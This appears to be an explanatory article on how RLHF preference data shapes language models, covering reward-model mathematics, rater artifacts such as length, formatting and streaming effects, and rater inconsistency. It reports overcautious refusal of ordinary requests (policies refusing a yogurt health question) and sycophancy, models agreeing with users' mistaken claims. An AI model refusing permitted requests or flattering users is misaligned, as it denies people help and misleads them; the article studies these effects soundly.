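# Rater artifacts in human preference data and what models learn about human values

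## How do models learn from human comparisons?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. People see two answers to the same request and pick the one they think is better. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model that predicts them, then trains the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT in 2022, and it became the standard way to make a raw language model usable by the public with the assistants that followed, including ChatGPT.

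Developers train models on people's choices because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. A programmer can reward a chess program for checkmate, but no comparable rule picks out a clear explanation or a kind letter. This is why Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes preference data as a "proxy signal". Developers also use comparisons because people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course. Researchers in AI alignment, who work on making AI systems do what people want, took up comparisons with the more ambitious aim of finding a way to train models on something as complicated as human values.

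A rater's choice between two answers reflects the rater's values, but also their taste in tone and layout, their culture, and the design of the screen. All of these influences reach the model in the same form.

### From one choice to a trained model

Before raters compare any responses, a developer pretrains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used more than 32 trillion tokens for the models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). By learning to predict text, the network picks up grammar, facts, and a good deal about what people praise and condemn in each other. But given only a question, it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would, instead of answering. Developers therefore follow pretraining with instruction tuning, in which the network learns from example conversations to reply to what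 a user asks.

Lambert's *Lecture 2* illustrates a preference comparison with the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence." The developer samples two answers from the model, which differ because the choice of each token involves chance. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter short wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the color to the way light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff" and adds that it is basically just physics. A rater chooses the answer about scattering. The preference comparison is the record of the prompt, both answers, and the rater's choice, usually without a reason for that choice.

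A dataset's rater pool is the people who made its comparisons, together with their instructions and working conditions. Developers mostly hire raters through vendors. Lambert puts a typical contract at about $500,000 and adds that buyers throw out much of the first batches while they work out what they want. Developers normally don't publish their instructions to raters. The answer options also vary. Anthropic's early Claude research used an eight-point scale that forced raters to favor one response, while Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, allowed ties. Almost every developer then reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected", so a strong preference and a slight one can produce the same training record.

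To get from choices to scores, developers borrow a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has a score r, and that the chance of a rater choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The sigmoid function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When two answers have equal scores, the probability is σ(0) = 0.5. If the answer about scattering has a score of 2.0 and the vague answer 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82. The model therefore predicts that raters will choose the better answer about 82% of the time.

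Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same prediction as 2.0 and 0.5, because only the difference between scores matters, so the scores have no natural zero. Raters also compare only answers to the same prompt, so a 2.0 for an explanation and a 1.0 for a poem do not show that the explanation is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, therefore recommends testing a reward model on unseen comparisons and downstream results rather than reading its raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

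The reward model is the network that supplies these scores. It usually starts as a copy of the pretrained language model, to which the developer attaches a final layer that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the network so as to reduce a loss for each comparison:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With the scores above, the loss is about 0.20 if the rater chose the answer about scattering. If the rater chose the vague one, the loss is about 1.70, and training changes the scores much more, pushing them towards each other. Developers typically go through the data only once, because further passes tend to make the network fit the particular comparisons too closely. A pretrained network already represents many properties of text, such as politeness or the presence of a bulleted list, so the comparisons only need to teach it how much each should count.

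The last step trains the policy, the language model that is to produce answers with high scores. It writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with:

objective = average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

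The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is useful because the reward model learned from answers of a certain kind, and its scores for very different text are extrapolated. No person needs to read the answers at this stage. If the reward model gives high scores to something other than quality, the policy will learn to produce it.

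Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes it as merging the two training steps into one supervised task on the comparisons. DPO raises the policy's probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model, and so still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

### What the method takes for granted

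This mathematics does not establish whether a click expresses a preference. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions in the standard pipeline: people have preferences about the answers, the rating task captures those preferences, and aggregation recovers the true signal when raters disagree. They treat these as matters of degree, and expect them to hold reasonably well where raters share an understanding of the criterion, have stable views and use an interface that does not distort those views. Comparisons with a clear difference in quality, like the one about the sky, plausibly meet these conditions, while political neutrality and emotional support are much harder cases.

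People may not always have a preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues point to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions were close to random when compared with their answers months earlier. Many respondents seem to have had no stable opinion but answered anyway. A rater who has to choose between two routine greetings is in much the same position. That choice is recorded in the same form as the one about the sky, and the loss function treats both the same way.

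Even a rater with firm views may answer a different question from the one the developer had in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive, and another as practical enough to act on. Each rater can be consistent, so repeating the question will not reveal the problem. Averaging their choices produces a score for a quality that none of them was judging.

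Pooling choices from many raters can hide disagreement between them. The 82 per cent in the worked case could describe a hundred people who each usually choose A but sometimes choose B, or 82 people who would always choose A and 18 who would always choose B. A reward model trained on the pooled choices learns the same difference of 1.5 either way. Outvoting the minority choices is sensible in the first case, where they are mostly error, but in the second they are the considered view of 18 people, which the score conceals. Ghafouri and colleagues leave this dispute largely to other researchers, arguing that one should establish whether responses are preferences before asking how to combine them. That order seems right, although a developer who trains a single reward model has in effect already answered both questions.

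### Artifacts, confounds and biases

An unwanted preference can enter at different points between the rater and the policy. The literature's vocabulary is inconsistent, so three terms need to be distinguished.

A rater artifact is a pattern in raters' choices that comes from who rated or how they rated, rather than from what they value in the answer. Presentation order is the textbook example, since raters may prefer whichever answer appears on the left. A developer can turn that bias into noise by shuffling the positions. Shuffling doesn't help when the cue is in the text itself, as it would be if hurried raters picked the answer that looked more thorough at a glance.

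A confound is a feature that correlates with good answers in the sample but doesn't make them good. In Lambert's example, the chosen answer is 23 words long and the rejected one is 19, though the rater may have cared only about the physics. If the better answers in a dataset are usually also longer, a reward model that just scores longer answers higher will predict the raters' choices fairly well. This can happen even if no rater makes a mistake, because the confound comes from which answers the developer happened to sample.

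A reward-model bias is a reward model's consistent preference for a feature its makers did not want rewarded, whatever its source. For example, *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) found that policies trained on HH-RLHF, a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" when harmlessness was weighted heavily. The reward model used in training gave such refusals high scores, while another reward model for the same objective, not used in training, penalised them.

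The yogurt case also shows why a biased reward model is not enough to conclude that the raters were biased. The raters may have liked refusals too much. But refusing may also have been the right answer to most of the dangerous requests in the data, which would make it a confound, or the fault may have arisen in training. The remedy depends on the cause, because better instructions for raters will not correct a lopsided sample of answers, and a more varied sample does little about a habit that raters bring to every pair.

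### The place of human comparisons in 2026

In 2022 and 2023, post-training consisted almost entirely of instruction tuning, then training a reward model, then reinforcement learning. According to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks became central in 2025, and by 2026 developers were training many specialist models and merging them into one.

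Much of the reward now comes from sources other than human comparisons. In mathematics and programming, software can compare an answer with a known solution or run tests, and developers call such rewards verifiable. For open-ended tasks, they increasingly use rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that rubrics divide quality into explicit criteria, which an AI judge assesses one by one. Constitutional AI, an older technique, has a model criticise and compare answers using written principles. According to Lambert in *Lecture 7*, human judgement was the only reliable source of feedback until models of about GPT-4's ability arrived. AI feedback is also cheaper and much faster to collect.

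Developers differ in how far they have moved away from human comparisons. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model, which gives a single score, and had the policy itself act as judge using rubrics. It reports needing "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". NVIDIA kept more of the older method. For the model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it made verifiable rewards the main stage of reinforcement learning but trained the chat specialist through several rounds of RLHF. It also mixed RLHF data into the training of another specialist, for instruction-following and factuality, and found that this helped preserve the quality of that specialist's responses.

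The judge in these rounds was a generative reward model, which reasons in text before it gives a score. Human preferences still influence this kind of judge. To train the corresponding judge for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used HelpSteer3, its own collection of human preferences, together with comparisons by visitors to Chatbot Arena and some synthetic safety data. In the related *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the engineers adjusted the judge's rewards for length and added a bonus for concise answers of sufficient quality, presumably because they suspected that length might affect the judge's scores. Rubrics can also be learned from human preferences. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used people's choices between research reports to train a model that writes the rubrics, and found the human preferences to be the most important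 part of the model's reward.

The two best-known American laboratories disclose less. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes training towards the values in a written constitution and mentions crowd workers who help with "preference selection". In its account of training, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers reinforcement learning and written policies but does not mention comparisons. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists vendor-created data and users' interactions with its products, either of which could include comparisons. Neither company gives a figure for how much of the reward depends on people's choices.

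Human comparisons thus supply a smaller part of the training signal than they did in 2022, but they are often used at an earlier stage, where a habit among raters can affect every score a judge later gives. They also matter most for questions of tone, advice and contested judgement, where no program can check the answer. In these cases, people's values influence the choice most and the method's assumptions are weakest.

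A model trained on human comparisons may learn something about human values, but some of what it learns may be only about the raters. One hope is that human values are a natural abstraction, a concept that any good learner would form from data. If so, a model might learn them despite the raters' habits. Otherwise, it is unclear what in the comparisons would lead a model to learn values rather than whatever else predicts the raters' choices.

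## Which features of an answer do raters reward?

Researchers can look for raters' preferences in the comparisons themselves, before anyone trains a reward model on them. For years they did this by picking a feature they suspected raters might like, such as length or politeness, measuring it in a dataset, and checking whether it predicted the raters' choices. This method can only test for preferences that researchers already suspect.

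In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) instead used an algorithm to propose the features. They applied it to seven datasets, including HH-RLHF and the votes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena).

### Finding preferences without guessing them

The method starts from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that similar texts get similar lists. For each pair, the researchers subtract the embedding of answer B from that of answer A. This gives 1,536 numbers that capture how the answers differ but that a reader can't interpret. To make the difference interpretable, they train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs it from only 32 numbers, of which about four are non-zero for a typical pair. This restriction tends to make each number represent one recognisable feature. For example, one number might be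 positive when only A uses emojis, negative when only B does, and zero when the answers do not differ in that respect.

To name each of these 32 features, the researchers show a language model five pairs of answers in which the feature is strong and ask what distinguishes the answers. The model gives a description such as "uses emojis". Another model then reads 300 more pairs and marks which answer in each fits the description better. The researchers keep only the descriptions whose marks correlate with the feature's values.

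The last step connects features to choices through a logistic regression:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model. β measures how strongly the feature is associated with being chosen when the answers are equally long. The researchers fit β for one feature at a time, so the coefficients for two features that usually occur together, such as headings and thoroughness, can both reflect the same choices by raters.

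They report each result as a change in the predicted win rate. Because they shuffle the positions of A and B, a change of +19 percentage points roughly means that an answer with the feature beats an equally long answer without it 59 or 60% of the time. A change of −48 points means that it wins about 26% of the time.

These are associations, and Movva and colleagues state that they cannot be sure the features cause raters' choices. They add that a model can learn a feature whether or not that feature causes the choices.

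A dataset can reveal a preference for a feature only if its paired answers differ in that feature. If both answers to every question took a secular view of life, adding more raters would not show whether people like secular answers. Movva and colleagues use "measurable preferences" for the features on which paired answers differ, and "expressed preferences" for those that also predict the raters' choices.

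Raters can only reward features that differ between the answers they see. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instructions, to start conversations about values, but showed them different kinds of answers. PRISM drew its answers independently from 21 models, and they differ mainly in style and in whether they engage at all, for instance by giving any substantive information about abortion. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers at a time under a prompt asking for "diverse values", so the answers differ in content, such as how much they discuss the environment or social justice. PRISM's raters may have cared just as much about the environment, but they had little chance to show it.

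The features account for much of what is predictable about raters' choices. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions from the features score 0.672 on average across five datasets, compared with 0.766 for a reward model that reads the full text. The features thus achieve about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The share is 93% on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, where the features miss most of what a reward model can learn.

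Some Community Alignment raters had written explanations of their choices, which the method did not use. About 60% of these explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33% for features picked at random.

Movva and colleagues also removed questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics and coding problems. Their results therefore show raters' tastes only on questions without such an answer, and are not evidence that raters care more about bullet points than about correctness.

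### Direct answers, visible structure and length

Raters in nearly every pool like answers that address the question directly. In Community Alignment, concrete and practical suggestions gained 36 points over answers that turned the question into an ethical or philosophical one. PRISM's raters favoured an informative answer over a refusal or a brief acknowledgement by 44 points, and Reddit users favoured concise, direct advice by 31.

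The other recurring preference is for structured formatting. Headings, lists and bold type gained 19 points on LMArena. In Community Alignment, narrative prose instead of a list lost 48 points, the largest effect in any of the seven datasets. Some of this formatting is clearly useful. One rater explained that a list made a planned cycling route easier to read and understand. But the regression doesn't separate lists that help the reader from lists that merely look organised.

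In an earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, just five to ten such concepts accounted for much of the signal in raters' choices that embeddings could predict.

Movva and colleagues hold length constant, so their results don't show whether raters reward it. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally asks users to compare the model they are talking to with an anonymous one. The current model's answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other model's, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. These are raw rates, so they also reflect any useful material in the extra tokens.

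Scale AI also found that users favoured answers that took longer to load, in a regression that controlled for length, formatting and model strength. Scale AI suggests that people subconsciously take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought. Waiting time is not part of the answer, so this preference would be a clear rater artifact. But Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, analysed LMArena votes and found that reasoning models, which generate lengthy reasoning before answering, were less popular than other models with the same benchmark scores, which he attributes to their slowness. Neither analysis varied the waiting time while keeping the answer the same.

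### Rater pools that want opposite things

Most of the preferences Movva and colleagues found appear in only one or a few datasets. The table gives the strongest in each of the five datasets they examined most closely, measured as the percentage-point change in win rate with answer length held equal.

| Dataset | Who chose | Most favoured | Most disliked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Visitors comparing answers to their own prompts | Headings, lists and bold type (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
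| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | Neutral tone without profanity (+14); no actionable harmful advice (+14) | Uncertainty or deflection (−14); going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | Participants encouraged to discuss contested topics | An informative answer instead of a refusal or brief reply (+44) | Answering only "yes" (−32) |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | Concrete, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48) |
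| Reddit | Forum users, through upvotes | Concise, direct advice (+31) | A brief reply without substance (−12) |

Features found separately in each dataset are hard to compare because their descriptions never quite match. The researchers therefore chose a set of general features and had a language model check for each one in 10,000 random pairs per dataset. Several preferences reversed from one dataset to another. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters strongly favoured an informal, expressive tone, while PRISM's raters disliked it, which was the largest effect in that dataset. Reddit users favoured a critical stance that stressed negative consequences, while Community Alignment's raters disliked it.

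The rater pools disagree most seriously about refusals. On LMArena, the feature is strongest in pairs where one model declines a sexual or otherwise harmful request and the other fulfils it, and voters almost always chose the answer that complied. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built around safety, fulfilling a harmful request put an answer at a 34-point disadvantage. Someone who asks LMArena for an erotic story presumably wants one, whereas a paid rater has instructions to follow and no personal interest in the story. Developers commonly mix such datasets, but the standard loss function can't represent that the choices came from people doing different jobs. The contradictory preferences may cancel out or affect the model in unintended ways.

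Even a strong effect in one pool of raters can be misleading about what they value. Answers that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points in Community Alignment, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. In one example, a user asks what to wear to a formal event, and the rejected answer begins by recommending thrift shops. In another, a beginner who wants to build a website is told about the environmental impact of web hosting. Raters seem to have rejected these answers because the sustainability content was irrelevant to the question. The prompt for diverse values had added it anyway, which makes the topic a confound. A reward model could still learn to penalise environmental concerns in general, including in answers to questions about the environment.

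Raters within the same pool also disagree. Movva and colleagues estimated how much the effect of each feature varies between annotators in Community Alignment, and found by far the largest variation in the preference for lists over prose. Prose was the most disliked feature in the dataset, but they estimate that 18% of annotators prefer it, a sizeable minority that a pooled score would hide. The strength of the preference between lists and prose also varied with age, gender and education, while attitudes to sustainability varied with country and politics.

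### Confident tone

The idea that confident answers mislead raters owes much to *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). In the study, people assessed generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. They preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness distorted their judgements about errors. Their overall preference scores also under-represented factuality and inconsistency. If people are worse at checking confident answers, their preference for those answers comes partly from missing errors and is therefore a rater artifact.

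Later work confirms that many raters dislike hesitation. On LMArena, cautious and noncommittal framing carried a 21-point penalty in the analysis by Movva and colleagues, and Caoui also found that voters strongly disliked tentative answers. In HH-RLHF, the penalty for expressing uncertainty or deflecting was 14 points. However, that description groups answers that admit some doubt with answers that change the subject, which raters have good reason to penalise. A reward model may not distinguish the two, and Movva and colleagues warn that it could learn to avoid uncertainty.

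PRISM's raters, who often discussed topics like abortion and religion, disliked answers that asserted definitive opinions (−8 points) and favoured a neutral, formal tone (+9). But they also disliked it when a model expressed uncertainty instead of answering (−10) and, even more, when it declined to express a view on a controversial topic (−14). They seem to have wanted the model to engage with the question while leaving room for disagreement. In Community Alignment, making the answer depend on the person's circumstances instead of giving a definitive recommendation hardly mattered (+1).

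Raters dislike answers that hold something back, but on contested questions many of them also dislike answers that take a side, so a general preference for confidence does not explain this pattern. The later results leave the more worrying part of the 2023 finding largely untested. Movva and colleagues dropped questions with objectively correct answers, so their analysis cannot show how often raters prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant correct one.

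### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to flatter users and go along with their views. A common explanation is that raters reward it, and the best-known evidence for this is in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). They described each pair of answers in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF by 23 features and used a Bayesian logistic regression to estimate how well each feature predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. All else being equal, raters also favored truthful answers.

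Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user's claim is wrong, or at least calls for some resistance. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid and then rate each answer from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The model's verdict on whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the human majority on 92% of 299 test items. For each dataset, the researchers then took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable.

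The resulting gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in LMArena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference appeared where agreement was appropriate. When users made valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and LMArena.

The datasets differ when the user is wrong. For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, but 23.4 on LMArena. LMArena's gap also grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points as the stakes rose from low to high, while HH-RLHF's shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the rating task puts people in different roles. An LMArena voter with a mistaken belief about a quarrel has to judge a correction of that belief. On Reddit, where voters are usually judging replies to somebody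 else, a critical stance was an advantage.

This revises the 2023 result without overturning it. A feature can be among the best available predictors and still shift few choices, and the newer gaps do not control for length or other features. Several of the researchers had helped to create Community Alignment, the dataset that comes out best, although two other graders ranked the lowest datasets in the same order. The case against raters in general is now weak, though it is fairly strong against LMArena's voters on moral questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even harmless agreement can create a confound. If most users in a dataset are right, raters will reward agreement for good reasons, and a model may learn that agreement itself is rewarded.

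### How LMArena adjusts its rankings for style

LMArena has a practical reason to measure tastes of this kind, since a developer could otherwise climb its leaderboard by making answers longer and better decorated. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to give a score to each language model, where a reward model would score each answer. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula:

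P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·z)

The two β terms are the models' scores, z contains the differences in style between their answers, and γ contains the weight of each difference. If long answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, the weight on length accounts for those wins, so they do not raise the wordy model's score. Li and colleagues divide the difference in length by the combined length of both answers. Twenty extra tokens count for 0.33 when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, and for 0.02 when they have 500 and 520.

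LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) adds emojis and tone to the features and gives a full set of coefficients. The last column of the table below converts each coefficient into an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even match when it leads by one normalised unit of that feature.

| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | 55.9% |
| Headers | 0.029 | 50.7% |
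| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 50.7% |
| Lists | 0.020 | 50.5% |
| Bold type | 0.014 | 50.3% |
| Emojis | −0.004 | 49.9% |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | 48.9% |

Raters reward length more than any other feature. In notes on a July release of 140,000 conversations, LMArena (2025) described the style coefficients as fairly stable over time.

The coefficients for formatting look much smaller than the 19 points that Movva and colleagues found in votes from the same site, partly because the units differ. LMArena's regression also gives every model its own score. If a popular model regularly uses headings, much of its success is attributed to that score, whereas Movva and colleagues count every win by an answer with more formatting. Tone shows a similar contrast. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time in the raw votes, probably in part because people also preferred the models that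 wrote them for other reasons.

Small coefficients can still change a ranking when models' scores are close. When Li and colleagues first adjusted for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. The later adjustment for tone and emojis lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick.

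An adjusted ranking does not necessarily reflect substance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational and that length may correlate with real quality. For example, a worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Subtracting the effect of length then also removes some of the credit for the explanation.

Arena still uses the adjustment, according to its *FAQ*, and publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site made the unadjusted ranking the default for search, after noticing that style had different effects there.

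According to the same log, Arena made two further corrections in May 2026. It had begun to turn some ordinary chats into comparisons, and found that voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left. It added one term to the regression to correct for this, and another to correct for an advantage for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. The bias towards the left is clearly a rater artifact, but the company effect is harder to classify. Voters may like continuity of style, or models may really do better when they continue a conversation begun by a model from the same company. Gemini models had already shown a smaller drop in later turns when another Gemini model had written the previous turn. In either case, the added term removes the advantage from the rankings.

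## Are these habits errors or real preferences?

A rater who picks the answer with the bulleted list may simply like lists. Regressions on raters' choices show which features are associated with winning a comparison, but they cannot distinguish a preference from an error. That requires an account of what the choices were supposed to express, which alignment research seldom supplies. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) and found that most do not define values and use preferences as a proxy for them.

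A workable way to separate errors from real preferences is to ask whether raters would stand by the choice. Four tests help answer this: whether they choose the same way later, whether they choose the same way when only the wording, order or display changes, whether the choice fits what they say matters to them, and whether they keep it after learning more or thinking further. No single test is enough, because a lifelong prejudice can be stable, and people can sincerely endorse a priority that never affects what they choose.

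### Choosing again later

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of comparisons, though the sample was tiny, at 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers left those slight preferences out of their later tests of models, whereas most developers record both slight and strong preferences as "chosen".

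Moral judgements may be somewhat more stable. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants changed their answers to repeated controversial scenarios about 10 to 18% of the time on average, and more often when they found the decision difficult or took longer to make it.

At least one group of people still preferred longer answers almost two years later. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants about 22 months after the original study. The share who used chatbots daily had risen from 5% to 32%, so any novelty had presumably worn off. Yet each extra 100 characters in an opening answer was still associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant chose it. The answers were short, averaging between 262 and 355 characters depending on the model, so another 100 characters is about a sentence, which may well contain something useful.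 The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the same people would prefer extra length in answers that are already several pages long.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Raters may contradict themselves for different reasons, and Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four categories. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference and answers only because the task requires an answer. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever considerations are salient, so it may change on another occasion. A measurement artifact arises when the procedure fails, for instance because the rater misreads the task. This category is narrower than that of rater artifacts. A genuine preference reflects the rater's values or tastes, even if these are not fully settled.

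To apply the categories, they searched PRISM and found 44 cases in which a person had rated the identical answer more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

| Category | Cases | Example | One rater's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
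| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection | 63, 85 |

The counts cover only ratings that had already failed the stability test, so they do not imply that most PRISM ratings reflect no real preference. In the wider search that produced these cases, 136 of 683 closely matching pairs (20%) differed by 15 points or more. PRISM's raters also used a slider without visible numbers, so some of the smaller differences may be slips of the hand.

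The classification depends partly on the researchers' reading of the content. They call an inconsistent rating a non-attitude when the content offers no plausible basis for a preference, so it is unsurprising that they classified all the inconsistent ratings of greetings as non-attitudes. One person who scored an accurate explanation of geocaching rules 89 and then 15 may have had a real opinion of the answer but stopped paying attention.

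Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether wording affects ratings, using data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. When two prompts made the same request in different words, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. However, the test used only three pairs of prompts, and a single researcher decided that the prompts in each pair were equivalent.

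Ghafouri and colleagues expect raters' choices to be sound in many cases where one answer is clearly better. They also accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that a developer can defensibly train on it. They object to giving the same treatment to responses that reflect no preference and to variation that comes from wording or order, which a model should not learn.

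### What happens without the inconsistent raters

The most striking claim Ghafouri and colleagues make is that removing highly inconsistent raters flips the majority harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by about 13 points. Nobody rated a PluriHarms prompt twice, so this result needed another measure of inconsistency. Three language models assigned the prompts to 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they then calculated:

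inconsistency = (variance of the rater's scores within the theme) / (expected variance of equally many scores drawn at random from the same rater)

A ratio far below 1 means the rater gave similar scores to prompts on that theme, while a ratio near 1 means those scores varied about as much as a random sample of the rater's scores. Raters with ratios below the median, the consistent half, gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than raters above it. The researchers also drew five raters at a time for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful, with 50 as the threshold. Drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts compared with drawing from the whole pool, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11.

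Both headline figures therefore overstate the effect of filtering. Seventeen prompts out of 150 is 11%, and the 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves of the pool, so dropping the inconsistent half would move the overall mean by only about half as much.

More seriously, the ratio may make raters look consistent when they have just judged by topic. Li and colleagues designed their prompts to run from benign to plainly harmful, with most in the disputed middle. A rater who distinguishes carefully between mild and severe prompts about self-harm will show a wide spread within that theme, while one who gives every mention of self-harm a 90 will look consistent. Judging by topic could also help explain why the "consistent" raters were harsher. The analysis does show that a developer's choice of raters can change verdicts on borderline prompts,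 but not that the stricter raters expressed their values more faithfully. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### Order and delivery

The order of the answers affects people only a little. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), preferences for the two positions differed by 5.1%, and even that gap may exist because stronger models wrote more of the second answers. When Kirk and colleagues showed four models side by side in random order, participants ranked the rightmost one best in 28.6% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. GPT-4o, simulating the same participants, preferred the model that came first in 44.9% of trials, so replacing people with an AI judge can make the order effect worse.

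The form of the question matters more. Participants in the same experiment scored each conversation and ranked the four models. The model with the highest score came first in the ranking only 68.8% of the time, even though both judgements were about the same conversations.

How an answer appears on the screen can have a much larger effect. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied compar:IA, a French government site where visitors vote between two anonymous models. From March 2026, when a model had already answered the same opening prompt, the site randomly showed visitors either a new answer as the model wrote it or a stored answer from the same model, which filled the screen in a fraction of a second.

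The same 265 texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually on the screen and 29% when they appeared all at once. Among answers that appeared gradually, those slowed by network congestion won no more often than the others, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points from doubling the wait. Voters seem to respond to seeing the text being written, and the congestion result is evidence against the idea that they take a longer wait as a sign of careful thought.

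Since the words were the same, this is a rater artifact on almost any definition, but the voters did not experience it as one. They called the stored version less complete, more superficial and more often incorrect. People who say they chose a longer answer because it was more complete may be just as sincere, but their explanation does not settle whether the answer was more complete.

### What raters say they want

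PRISM allows a fuller test of whether choices match stated priorities, because participants said, before talking to any model, how much seven attributes of an answer mattered to them. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), the same three researchers, Chen, Zheng and Zhu, compared these statements with the ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 answers from 21 models.

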